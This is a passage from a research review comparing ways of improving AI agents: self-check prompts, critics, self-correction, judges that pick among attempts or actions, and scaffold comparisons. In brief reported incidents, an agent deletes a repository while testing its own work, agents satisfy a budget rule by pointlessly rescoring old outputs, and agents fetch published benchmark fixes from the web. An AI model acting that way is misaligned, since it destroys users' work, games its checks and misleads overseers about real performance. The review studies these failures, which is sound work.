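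The researchers do not apply the formula to the improved agent. If all 5 points of the improvement are outright wins, a win rate of 44% gives an expected time of 340 minutes and a speed-up of 1.19 times. The improvement would then save 20 minutes per task, about 5% of the original working time.

The agent's extra work has to fit within those 20 minutes. Running four attempts in parallel leaves nearly all of that time for the additional checks and the judge, while running them one after another takes 13.5 minutes and leaves less than seven.

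Human review and rework take up most of the remaining time. At a win rate below 28%, using the model would take longer than working without it, because reviewing its output would take the professional more time than the wins would save. Even if the model always won, the speed-up would be only 3.6 times.

The professional could also keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R)/w, and the same 5 points raise the speed-up from 1.39 to 1.57 times. This formula assumes that the model has the same chance of winning on every task. If it won 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but the expected time would be 651 minutes, far longer than a person needs alone. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula can also overestimate the time, because a professional would improve the request after each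 failure and get faster at reviewing.

Twenty minutes may also overestimate the time that better formatting saves, because the formula counts every loss as a full redo, while a person can fix a title that runs off a slide in a minute or two. Other experts who rated GPT-5's losing deliverables most often called them "acceptable but subpar". About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work, which formatting checks would do little to prevent.

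### Testing the instruction by itself

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of making agents check their work. They used seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. They also created 18 visual tasks, such as building a game or an interactive sales chart, and had people compare each result with one the same model had made without the extra checking.

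The simplest design, which resembles OpenAI's prompt, tells the agent to run its finished work as a user would, inspect the output and fix any defects. On visual tasks, the agent must also render the result and try its main functions. Other designs remind the agent to check its work along the way, or stop it when it tries to finish and make it check again. The most elaborate design adds a critic, a separate model that examines the work, runs its own tests and reports problems for the agent to fix.

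| Form of checking | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench Verified, points | Visual tasks, net preference | Cost on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | −3.2 | 1.03–1.08× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | −3.2 | 0.90–1.12× |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | +2.7 | up to 1.76× |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | +13.2 to +23.8 | 1.13–1.25× |

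Net preference is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, so ties count for neither side.

The instruction helped more in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, than at the end of the user's request. In the system prompt, it added 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified. At the end of the request, the same words added 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 1.1. The results for individual models varied much more, from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 12.6, though much of this could be chance because there were so few tasks.

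Agents with the instruction did better on programming tasks but wrote no more text on average than agents without it, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the gain. Longer reasoning could explain any gain from OpenAI's prompt, which requires much more work.

On visual tasks, which are closer to slide decks, the instruction did not improve results. The effect was slightly negative but well within the margin of error, roughly 10 points or more with 18 tasks and at most 252 comparisons per design. This makes it less certain that a checking prompt alone would have raised GPT-5's win rate. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, and OpenAI's prompt was far more specific about which faults to look for.

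Checks can also do damage. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a server that publishes a website from a code repository. It passed without the checking instruction, but when given the instruction, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the site. The agent rebuilt the repository but still failed the task. A scaffold could avoid such failures by running destructive tests on a copy.

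Averaged across designs, the critic did better than the agent's own checks on all three sets of tasks, and it added little cost because it was a cheap model. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max translated an old COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original program left out, which broke the required file format. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it.

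Zhang and colleagues also varied what the critic could see. On visual tasks, a critic that received only the request and the changed files achieved a net preference of 21.2 points, compared with 13.2 for one that also read the agent's transcript. Requiring the critic to look at the rendered result raised these figures to 23.8 and 21.6. Using a critic was clearly better than using none, but the differences between critics are too small to be conclusive with only 18 tasks.

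A longer instruction is not necessarily better. *When Agent Governance Helps* compared a single sentence about verification with a long set of working rules on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. The sentence raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.59, while the long rules lowered it to 0.39. Shortening the rules to about 1,200 characters raised the score to 0.48, which suggests that their length caused some of the harm. With only 20 tasks, the sentence's advantage was not statistically significant. GPT-5 still improved with OpenAI's long prompt, but a smaller model may have more trouble following so many rules.

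### Rereading an answer and testing it

The critic in the COBOL example found the fault by running the program. In much of the earlier research on self-correction, models were given their own answers and had to find the mistakes by reasoning alone. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way.

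More recent results are better but depend strongly on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without tools or outside feedback. Averaged across the models, accuracy improved on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT problems, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors. In these problems, the model has to find true or false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Checking a solution is easier than finding one because the model only has to go through the conditions.

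Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong answers the model repairs and how many right ones it spoils. If the initial accuracy is *a*, the model repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of its right ones, the final accuracy is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

This improves accuracy only if *a* is below r/(r + d). On SAT problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 73% of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones, so its accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers but spoiled 38% of its right ones. At those rates, revision helps only if the initial accuracy is below 34%. Haiku started at 35% and fell to 34.5%.

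The formula also shows why the same tendency to revise answers can help a weak model and harm a strong one. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers it could make wrong for every wrong answer it could correct. In Stav and colleagues' results, the strongest models still improved, but by less.

These experiments were probably favourable to self-correction. The researchers chose tasks where they thought revision might help, and the revised answers took two or three model calls instead of one. They did not test whether using the extra computation another way would have helped as much.

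The SAT result means a check can work without new information if there is an explicit rule to apply. An agent can check a revenue total the same way, by adding up the orders again. The layout of a slide is harder to check from the file alone, because the file gives the size of a text box, but the program that displays the slide determines where each line breaks.

*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found that this gap causes many of the remaining faults in good work. Agents had to rebuild 500 scientific diagrams as editable slides. In otherwise acceptable slides, text problems accounted for 53% of the lost points, and text wrapping onto an extra line lost more points than any other single fault.

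They also counted how often agents looked at their slides and how often they edited them. Across 27 combinations of model and settings, the score had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of looks but only 0.26 with the number of edits. This does not prove that looking improves the slides, because higher reasoning settings increase both looking and general performance. A model also has to recognise a fault and know how to repair it. At their highest settings, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna looked at their slides about equally often, 6.8 and 6.5 times per task, but Sol scored 49 out of 100 and Luna 31.

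*SeaSlides* (2026) describes a slide-making system that starts with the checks that need the least compute. It collects error messages from the software that builds the file, then runs scripts that detect blank pages and signs of overflowing text. The agent looks at the rendered slides only after fixing whatever these checks find, so it doesn't use images to find simple faults. OpenAI's prompt starts with the images, which takes more compute but does not depend on a script being able to detect the fault.

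The strongest reason to expect network access to improve office work is that a GET request can fetch facts the agent lacks, such as the current exchange rate. Images and scripts cannot supply those facts. If the only rate an agent has is outdated, rereading the slide will not reveal the error. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, makes the general point that self-criticism cannot identify information the model lacks.

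### Agents that stop too early

Many agents submit before using the time or information available to them. This is especially harmful in open-ended work, which has no clear end point.

In one set of experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge would like. Claude could learn the judge's preferences by having poems scored, up to a fixed budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 scores. With larger budgets, Claude used more scores but a smaller share of the budget.

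The experimenters first changed the prompt to tell the agent that near-perfect results were possible and give it general advice on how to search for them. The agent achieved better results without using more scores, although it wrote about 1.3 times as much text with the largest budget. With a budget of 1,000, adding only the statement that the task was learnable raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalised scale. Developers can rarely say this honestly, because nobody knows in advance whether a new problem has a near-perfect solution.

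Changes to the scaffold had mixed effects. One version answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually wrote that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of the budget left on average. Another version accepted a submission only after the agent had used 95% of its scores. The agents met this condition by having large batches of poems from old prompts rescored, which taught them little.

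Clearing the agent's memory after each submission worked better. The scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh copy that received the files and a summary of the work so far. Together with the new prompt, this roughly doubled the result at every budget. A scaffold that regularly condensed the record of earlier steps also did well. With a budget of 1,000 scores, both methods used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the prompt alone, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

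Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested how strict the guidance should be. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, chose 10,000 training examples from a collection of 665,000. The scaffold trained a small model on them, reported its average score on eight benchmarks, and let the agent try again, for ten rounds. Training on randomly chosen examples gave an average score of 31.9, and training on the whole collection gave 37.1.

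| Guidance for the agent | Mean of best scores | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 |
| Must give evidence and a hypothesis each round | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 |
| Must adapt a published method each round | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 |

The optional guidance made results more consistent but did not raise the best score. The agents mentioned a wider range of ideas, then mostly went back to adjusting how many examples came from each source. Requiring them to adapt a published method raised the share of rounds that tried a new type of strategy from 27% to 67%, and one session reached a score of 34.9. Its strategy was to choose examples that were difficult for the small model but leave out the most difficult ones, because they were likely to be faulty.

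The other strict scaffold made the agents cite evidence in 91% of rounds, up from 57%, yet it lowered the average result. Kang and colleagues caution that the strict scaffolds combined several requirements, so it is unclear which requirements helped or hurt. Each average also comes from only a few sessions.

A developer who can run only one session gains about 0.3 points on average from adapting published methods, but risks a result near the bottom of the range. The wide range is more useful to someone who can run several sessions and keep the best. In this task, the developer can pick the best session by its benchmark score, without an AI judge.

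## Experiments with best-of-N sampling and an AI judge

A judge of finished attempts must read several long records of commands and output and find the one that ended in a correct result. This is hard because many failed attempts end in a state that looks plausible. Kwok and colleagues built LLM-as-a-Verifier to make this choice with an ordinary language model and no extra training. Other researchers have the judge choose each action before the agent takes it.

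### How LLM-as-a-Verifier chooses

The judge reads two attempts side by side and gives each a score from 1 to 20. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one, and an ordinary judge reports only the most probable. Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 60% to 18 and 40% to 17 for one attempt, and 60% to 18 and 40% to 19 for the other. An ordinary judge gives both attempts 18. Kwok and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by probability, which gives 17.6 and 18.4.

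A single reading can still be unlucky, so the judge scores each pair eight times. It also does this separately for three criteria: whether the attempt meets every requirement of the task, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the record is free of errors and other signs of failure. An attempt's score in a comparison is therefore

score = average over 3 criteria and 8 repetitions of Σ (mark × probability of that mark)

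The scaffold rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and divides one win between the two attempts according to the difference:

A's share of the win = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each attempt half a win, and the largest possible difference gives the better one 73%.

Comparing every pair gets expensive as the number of attempts grows. Five attempts form 10 pairs, but 20 attempts form 190, and each pair needs 24 readings. The scaffold saves comparisons with a tournament:

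1. It arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each one with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first place and once in second, which cancels out any preference the judge has for one position.
2. It takes the attempts with the best results so far as reference points, which Kwok and colleagues call pivots.
3. It compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
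4. It submits the attempt with the highest average share of wins.

Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on 20 attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs raised the success rate to 67.4% and took 13,111 comparisons across the benchmark. The tournament with one pivot reached 65.8%, almost nine tenths of the improvement, with about a fifth as many comparisons (2,570).

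### The database query

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to replace a slow database query with a faster one that returns the same output. Kwok and colleagues examined two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, both of which produced a faster query. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new query. In the failed attempt, the agent gave up on the original query twice, then copied the database, added indexes to speed up searches, and ran the original query on the copy.

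This comparison was unsound because the query returns only the first 500 rows in a certain order, and when several rows tie for the last places, the indexed copy can return different ones. The new query matched the output from the copy but failed the benchmark's hidden test.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, usually noticed the problem when it reasoned about the two attempts, but described it in mild terms, as if it were a minor flaw. Kwok and colleagues had it compare the attempts 100 times in each of three ways:

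| Scoring | Right attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mark from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If a scaffold broke the 88 ties at random, the plain judge would choose correctly about 56 times. Expected scores therefore helped, but less than one might expect from eliminating the ties, because almost a third of the comparisons on the five-point scale now favoured the wrong attempt.

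Ties were less common across the whole benchmark, where the plain judge tied in 27% of comparisons between a right and a wrong attempt. Moving from the coarsest scale to 20 marks raised the share of pairs that the expected scores ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using 16 repetitions instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, and combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. Even in the best of these results, the judge ranked more than a fifth of the pairs wrongly.

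A stronger judge also helps, but some of the strongest models do not provide the probabilities that the method needs. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of the two attempts, which Gemini 2.5 Flash read before scoring them. With a single scoring pass, this approach ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 scored the attempts itself.

### Gains against the ceiling

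In the main test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 attempted each task five times and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of the attempts. This raised the success rate from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%. At least one attempt succeeded on 92.1% of the tasks, so selection by the judge achieved 38% of the possible improvement.

With only 89 tasks, this means 77 successes instead of an average of 74. A perfect judge would have achieved 82. The gain of three tasks could be due to chance. If the gap between 74 and 82 came from 16 tasks on which GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time, choosing attempts at random would gain at least three tasks about one time in ten. The 20-attempt experiment is better evidence that the method works, because its gain of nearly 15 points is equivalent to 13 tasks.

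Kwok and colleagues also tried two other scaffolds. With Terminus-Kira, having the judge choose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 gave 79.4%, compared with a published 74.7% for a single attempt with the same model and scaffold. With Terminus-2, having the judge choose among attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex gave 71.2%, but the published scores listed beside this result are for other models, so they do not show how much the judge added.

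For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose from three attempts, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%. The judge's choices scored 78.2%, about a quarter of the way from that average to the maximum possible score of 84.4%.

However, a developer with access to all three models would normally use the best one. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, and adding two more models and a judge raised that by 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500. Even if the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.8, Miller's formula would give a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points around that difference, so the benefit over using the best model alone is uncertain.

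### Choosing among attempts on a desktop

Agents that use a computer through its screen leave records made mostly of screenshots, which are harder to compare than lists of commands. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) turned these records into text before judging them. For each action, a model receives screenshots from before and after, with a marker where the agent clicked and an enlarged view of that area, and describes what changed. The judge then receives the descriptions for all the attempts, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks one attempt in a single multiple-choice question.

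The experiments used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a Linux desktop. GPT-5 succeeded on 62.6% of tasks with one attempt and 69.9% when the judge chose among ten attempts. For GPT-5 Mini, choosing among ten attempts raised the success rate from 49.8% to 60.2%, still below GPT-5's rate with one attempt.

The notes and the side-by-side comparison both seem to matter. Choosing from the same ten GPT-5 Mini attempts, a judge that saw only screenshots reached 56.0%, and one that read a short summary of each attempt reached 55.0%. An adapted version of WebJudge, an existing judge for web tasks, reached only 50.4%, barely better than picking an attempt at random. It rated each attempt separately from 1 to 5, and the scaffold broke ties at random. Coarse scores probably caused part of this failure, as they did in the database example.

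GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures on 159 tasks, and the judge picked a successful attempt on 78.4% of them. The published figures imply that a random choice would have been right on about 62% of these tasks, and that a perfect judge would have scored about 79.5% on the whole benchmark. The judge therefore achieved about 43% of the possible improvement over random choice.

The researchers inspected the choices that the benchmark had marked as wrong and accepted many as correct, because the benchmark's scripts often accept only one way of doing a task. This raised the judge's accuracy on the 159 tasks to 92.8%. They did not recheck the choices marked as right, so the correction could only raise the accuracy. Of the 12 remaining mistakes, eight came from errors in the notes, such as a missed minus sign. In the other four, the agent had changed a file with code and then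 overwritten the change through the graphical interface. The judge chose these attempts over ones that did everything in code because their many visible actions produced fuller notes.

Mixing models raised the ceiling more reliably than the score. With four attempts per task, the results were:

| Models making the attempts | Judge's choice | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
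| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| Both of these, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

The pool of four models had the highest ceiling, but the judge did worse with it than with four attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. A weaker model sometimes solves a task that the others cannot, but it also gives the judge more wrong attempts to choose from. The best result, 72.6%, came from five attempts each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and was just above the human score of 72.4%.

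Training has since brought much smaller models close to these scores. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports that training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld from 41.8% to 68.7%, which is within about a point of GPT-5's score with ten attempts and a judge.

### Choosing every action

A judge can also choose among proposed actions at every step of a single attempt. In the version Bhandari and colleagues tested, the judge reads the task, everything that has happened so far and the proposals, but not the reasoning behind them.

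The agents used two models, K2-Horizon with 375 billion parameters and Qwen3.6 with 35 billion. The judges were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each combination made four attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The pass rates below are averaged over the two judges, and the other ranges show the difference between the judges.

| Agent's model | Proposals per step | Pass rate | Average steps | Output tokens |
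|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 (no judge) | 73.3% | 70 | 1× |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9× |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3× |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 (no judge) | 47.5% | 65 | 1× |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7× |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7× |

Both agents, Qwen3.6 and K2-Horizon, did better with a judge. Two proposals per step made little difference in early tests, while four added about five points. Going from four proposals to eight raised Qwen3.6 from 53% to 58% with Kimi-K3 as the judge, but left it at about 52% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. K2-Horizon did slightly worse with eight proposals than with four under either judge.

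The size of the gains is uncertain because there are only 89 tasks. All eight settings with a judge scored above the agents working alone, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to chance alone. However, the four settings for each agent are compared with the same four unassisted runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, all four gains would look too large.

The judges mostly chose actions that moved the work forward. They picked more proposals that edited a file or ran a test, and fewer that only read files, than random choice would have. They also preferred proposals that combined several commands. This last preference helps explain why attempts took 40% to 50% fewer steps, so the agent's work did not necessarily fall by as much.

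The gains had different causes in the two agents. K2-Horizon ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, less often than before, but it submitted wrong work about as often. In one task, the agent had to reproduce the behaviour of a compiled program in a new C file. In all four unassisted attempts, K2-Horizon kept analysing the program and never wrote the file. With a judge, it had worked out the method by step 47, but most of its eight proposals for the next step were for more analysis. The judge, Kimi-K3, picked the proposal to write a first draft. K2-Horizon corrected the draft over about 30 more steps and passed.

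With eight proposals, Qwen3.6 improved mainly because it submitted wrong work in 35% of attempts, down from 45%. One task limited every folder to 30 items. In three of the four attempts without a judge, Qwen3.6 put 330 items in one folder and never checked the limit. With Kimi-K3 as the judge, two of the eight proposals at step 5 contained a program for the task, and Kimi-K3 rejected the one whose layout would have broken the limit.

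The preference for visible progress can also cause failures. In a task about merging user data, Qwen3.6 passed all four attempts without a judge. Six of its eight proposals used the required labels, but five of these wrote the program without running it. Kimi-K3 chose a proposal that ran its program immediately but used the wrong labels. The agent later tested the result against its own labels, the test passed, and Kimi-K3 accepted the submission.

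Bhandari and colleagues also used a language model to check for bad habits in attempts at 36 hard tasks. Repeating a failed action without changing the approach was 14 to 18 percentage points less common with a judge. However, the researchers picked tasks that K2-Horizon had failed at least once without help, which makes its unassisted attempts look worse than they usually are. The model that checked for bad habits was also a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two judges. The fall in the number of steps is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a model's classifications.

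### Whether the judge should do the task itself

Both judges were stronger than the agents they helped. Bhandari and colleagues cite a score of about 88% for Kimi-K3 working alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they give 82% in one place and 90% in another. The best assisted agent scored 78%, though the judges' scores come at least partly from a different scaffold. A developer with access to either judge would probably solve more tasks by using it as the agent.

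Having the judge do the task itself might not take more compute than having it guide another model. In an average attempt with four proposals per step, Kimi-K3 wrote 67,000 tokens to guide K2-Horizon, which wrote another 196,000. K2-Horizon alone needed 72,000 tokens to do the task. These counts exclude the text the judge had to read, which included the full history of the attempt at every step. Bhandari and colleagues do not report how many tokens the judges would need to do the tasks themselves. They describe their work as "more of a thought experiment rather than a practical approach", mainly because of the extra compute.

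LLM-as-a-Verifier avoids this objection in its main test because it used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts by GPT-5.5, a newer and more expensive model. A judge can therefore be useful even if it can't do the task as well as the agent. The comparable test for choosing actions is whether an agent's own model can serve as the judge.

### Agents that judge their own actions

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, ran this test independently of Bhandari and colleagues and at about the same time. Their main agent used TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line work, and made three attempts at each of 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite. With eight proposals per step, the judge either saw all eight and picked one, scored each separately, or compared them in pairs in a tournament based on the one by Kwok and colleagues.

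| Judge | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, all eight at once | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B with extra training, in pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all eight at once | 68.0% |

Having TMAX-9B score each proposal separately worked only slightly better than showing it all eight at once. The same method worked well with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, so TMAX-9B often proposed a good action and failed to recognise it. With Sol as the judge, a single attempt succeeded almost as often as at least one of three unassisted attempts (69.4%). The number of proposals mattered far less than the judge. Going from four to eight proposals raised the success rate from 64.6% to 68.0% with Sol, and from 54.4% to 54.8% when TMAX-9B compared pairs.

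Self-judging led to 14 more successful attempts out of 294, a gain that could be partly chance, but further tests make it more credible. Kang and colleagues tried self-judging in seven other combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The pass rate rose by 1.3 to 5.6 points in six of them and stayed the same in the seventh. Self-judging can help large models as well as small ones. In one of these tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, went from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

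When comparing pairs, however, the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 600 when it saw all the proposals at once. Having it answer only "A" or "B", without reasoning, cut the estimated cost of running TMAX-9B by about a fifth and raised its pass rate, but it lowered the pass rate with the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of TMAX.

Kang and colleagues did not compare self-judging with longer reasoning before a single action, so self-judging may not be the best use of the extra tokens.

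The extra training used about 117,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol to make a copy of TMAX-9B judge more like Sol, while the original continued to propose the actions. The copy's top choice matched Sol's in 39% of situations before the training and 58% afterwards. Two thirds of the remaining clear mistakes were about what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. A judge of finished attempts has less need to predict this, because it can see the results.

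### How the two designs compare

Kang and colleagues also tested both designs with the same agents and tasks, so the results can be compared directly. In the first four rows, the agent's own model does all the judging.

| Design | Environments | TMAX-4B | TMAX-9B | TMAX-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no judge | 1 | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Best of three attempts | 3 | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% |
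| Best of eight actions at each step | 1 | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Both | 3 | 39.8% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| Both, with a trained judge of actions | 3 | 46.9% | 66.3% | 80.6% |

For the two larger models, choosing actions and choosing attempts gave nearly the same gain. Combining them gave at least the sum of the two separate gains. Choosing actions improves each attempt, and choosing among attempts can then filter out some of the remaining failures. The smallest model chose attempts worse than random selection would have, but only by about four tasks out of 98.

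The comparison may understate how much choosing among attempts can help, because the judge in these tests used only one pivot and two readings per pair, while Kwok and colleagues used eight readings for each of three criteria. With TMAX-9B, choosing with this judge gained 26% of the headroom, compared with 38% in their main Terminal-Bench test.

When the judge had extra training, using it to choose each action was more cost-effective than running more ordinary attempts. With one attempt and eight proposed actions per step, TMAX-9B scored 57.1%, matching the best of five ordinary attempts at about a third of the estimated token cost. With three attempts, the trained judge reached 66.3% and cost less than seven ordinary attempts, the best of which reached 59.2%. These cost estimates use the market price of a similar small model and exclude the cost of training the judge.

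The cost of best-of-N sampling is easier to predict, because almost all of it goes on the attempts. In the OSWorld experiment, one attempt by GPT-5 cost $0.72, writing the notes cost $0.11 and choosing among ten attempts cost $0.03. If the figure for the notes applies to each attempt, ten attempts and a judge cost about $8.30 per task. A better judge would add little to that total, so it is a sensible place to spend more.

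When attempts run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one and then for the judge. On OSWorld, attempts took 15 minutes on average, and writing the notes and choosing an attempt took about 11 more. When the judge chooses actions, the agent waits for it at every step, though there are fewer steps. In the experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, the share of attempts that hit the eight-hour time limit rose from 2.0% to 4.4% for Qwen3.6 with eight proposals. For K2-Horizon it rose from zero to 1.5%, which may help explain why eight proposals worked no better than four.

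The number of environments matters most outside a benchmark, because a user's computer usually provides only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that virtual machines only partly solve this, since separate copies of a desktop can still share an email account, an online folder or a shopping cart.

Choosing actions avoids this problem, but it does not make the chosen action safe. If all eight proposals would delete a file the user needs, the judge still has to pick one. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping restricted permissions and human approval for actions that are sensitive or impossible to undo.

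## Comparisons of different scaffolds around the same model

Most developers run a model inside a finished scaffold, such as Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode, rather than building one from separate parts such as a checking prompt and a judge. To measure how much the choice of scaffold matters, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolds. Some find almost no effect on accuracy, while others report gaps of more than 20 percentage points for a single model.

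### A rerun as the yardstick

*MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into four parts:

score = average + model effect + scaffold effect + pairing effect + variation between runs

The pairing effect is large when a scaffold suits one model and hinders another. It can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs if a study runs each combination only once.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol on 16 engineering design tasks, once in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and once in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The model scored higher in mini-SWE-agent on four tasks and lower on eleven. Sonnet 5.5 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code on eight tasks and lower on five. There were no repeat runs in the same scaffold, so it is unclear how many of these scores would have changed anyway.

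*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same one. It counts how many tasks flip, meaning they pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of tasks flipped when the same scaffold was rerun, and 13% flipped when the scaffold was changed. Changing the model flipped 26%.

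They also checked whether any scaffold reliably won particular tasks. With two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which two scaffolds got different results on the same task in both of two runs. The scaffold that won the first time won again in five cases and lost in seven, about what chance would produce.

The flip rate shows how far a score can move by chance. If a share *F* of tasks flips between identical runs, a score averaged over *r* runs of *n* tasks has a standard deviation of

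√(F / 2nr)

With a flip rate of 13%, the score on one run of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If a researcher tested three equally good scaffolds on one such run each, the highest score would exceed the lowest by about 6 points on average.

A fair comparison also needs equal access to information. In Liu and Han's early tests, agents could use the internet, and 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Of the scored attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked network access. Otherwise, a scaffold with better web tools could have scored higher by finding more published fixes.

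### Small differences in accuracy

Liu and Han, of Shandong University, compared Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The first version of their study, from October 2026, covered five models, and a revision in November covered seven. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted 447 others. The pass rates on the larger set were as follows, averaged where they repeated the run:

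| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9% | 66.6% | 69.7% |

Claude Code is the most elaborate of the three scaffolds and mini-SWE-agent the simplest, but their average results differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). For each individual model, the interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points between the two.

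The DeepSeek results show why one run can mislead. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference in that run alone. Across both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Scaffold choice made little difference on spreadsheets either. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited 400 spreadsheets twice in each scaffold, and the intervals ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds.

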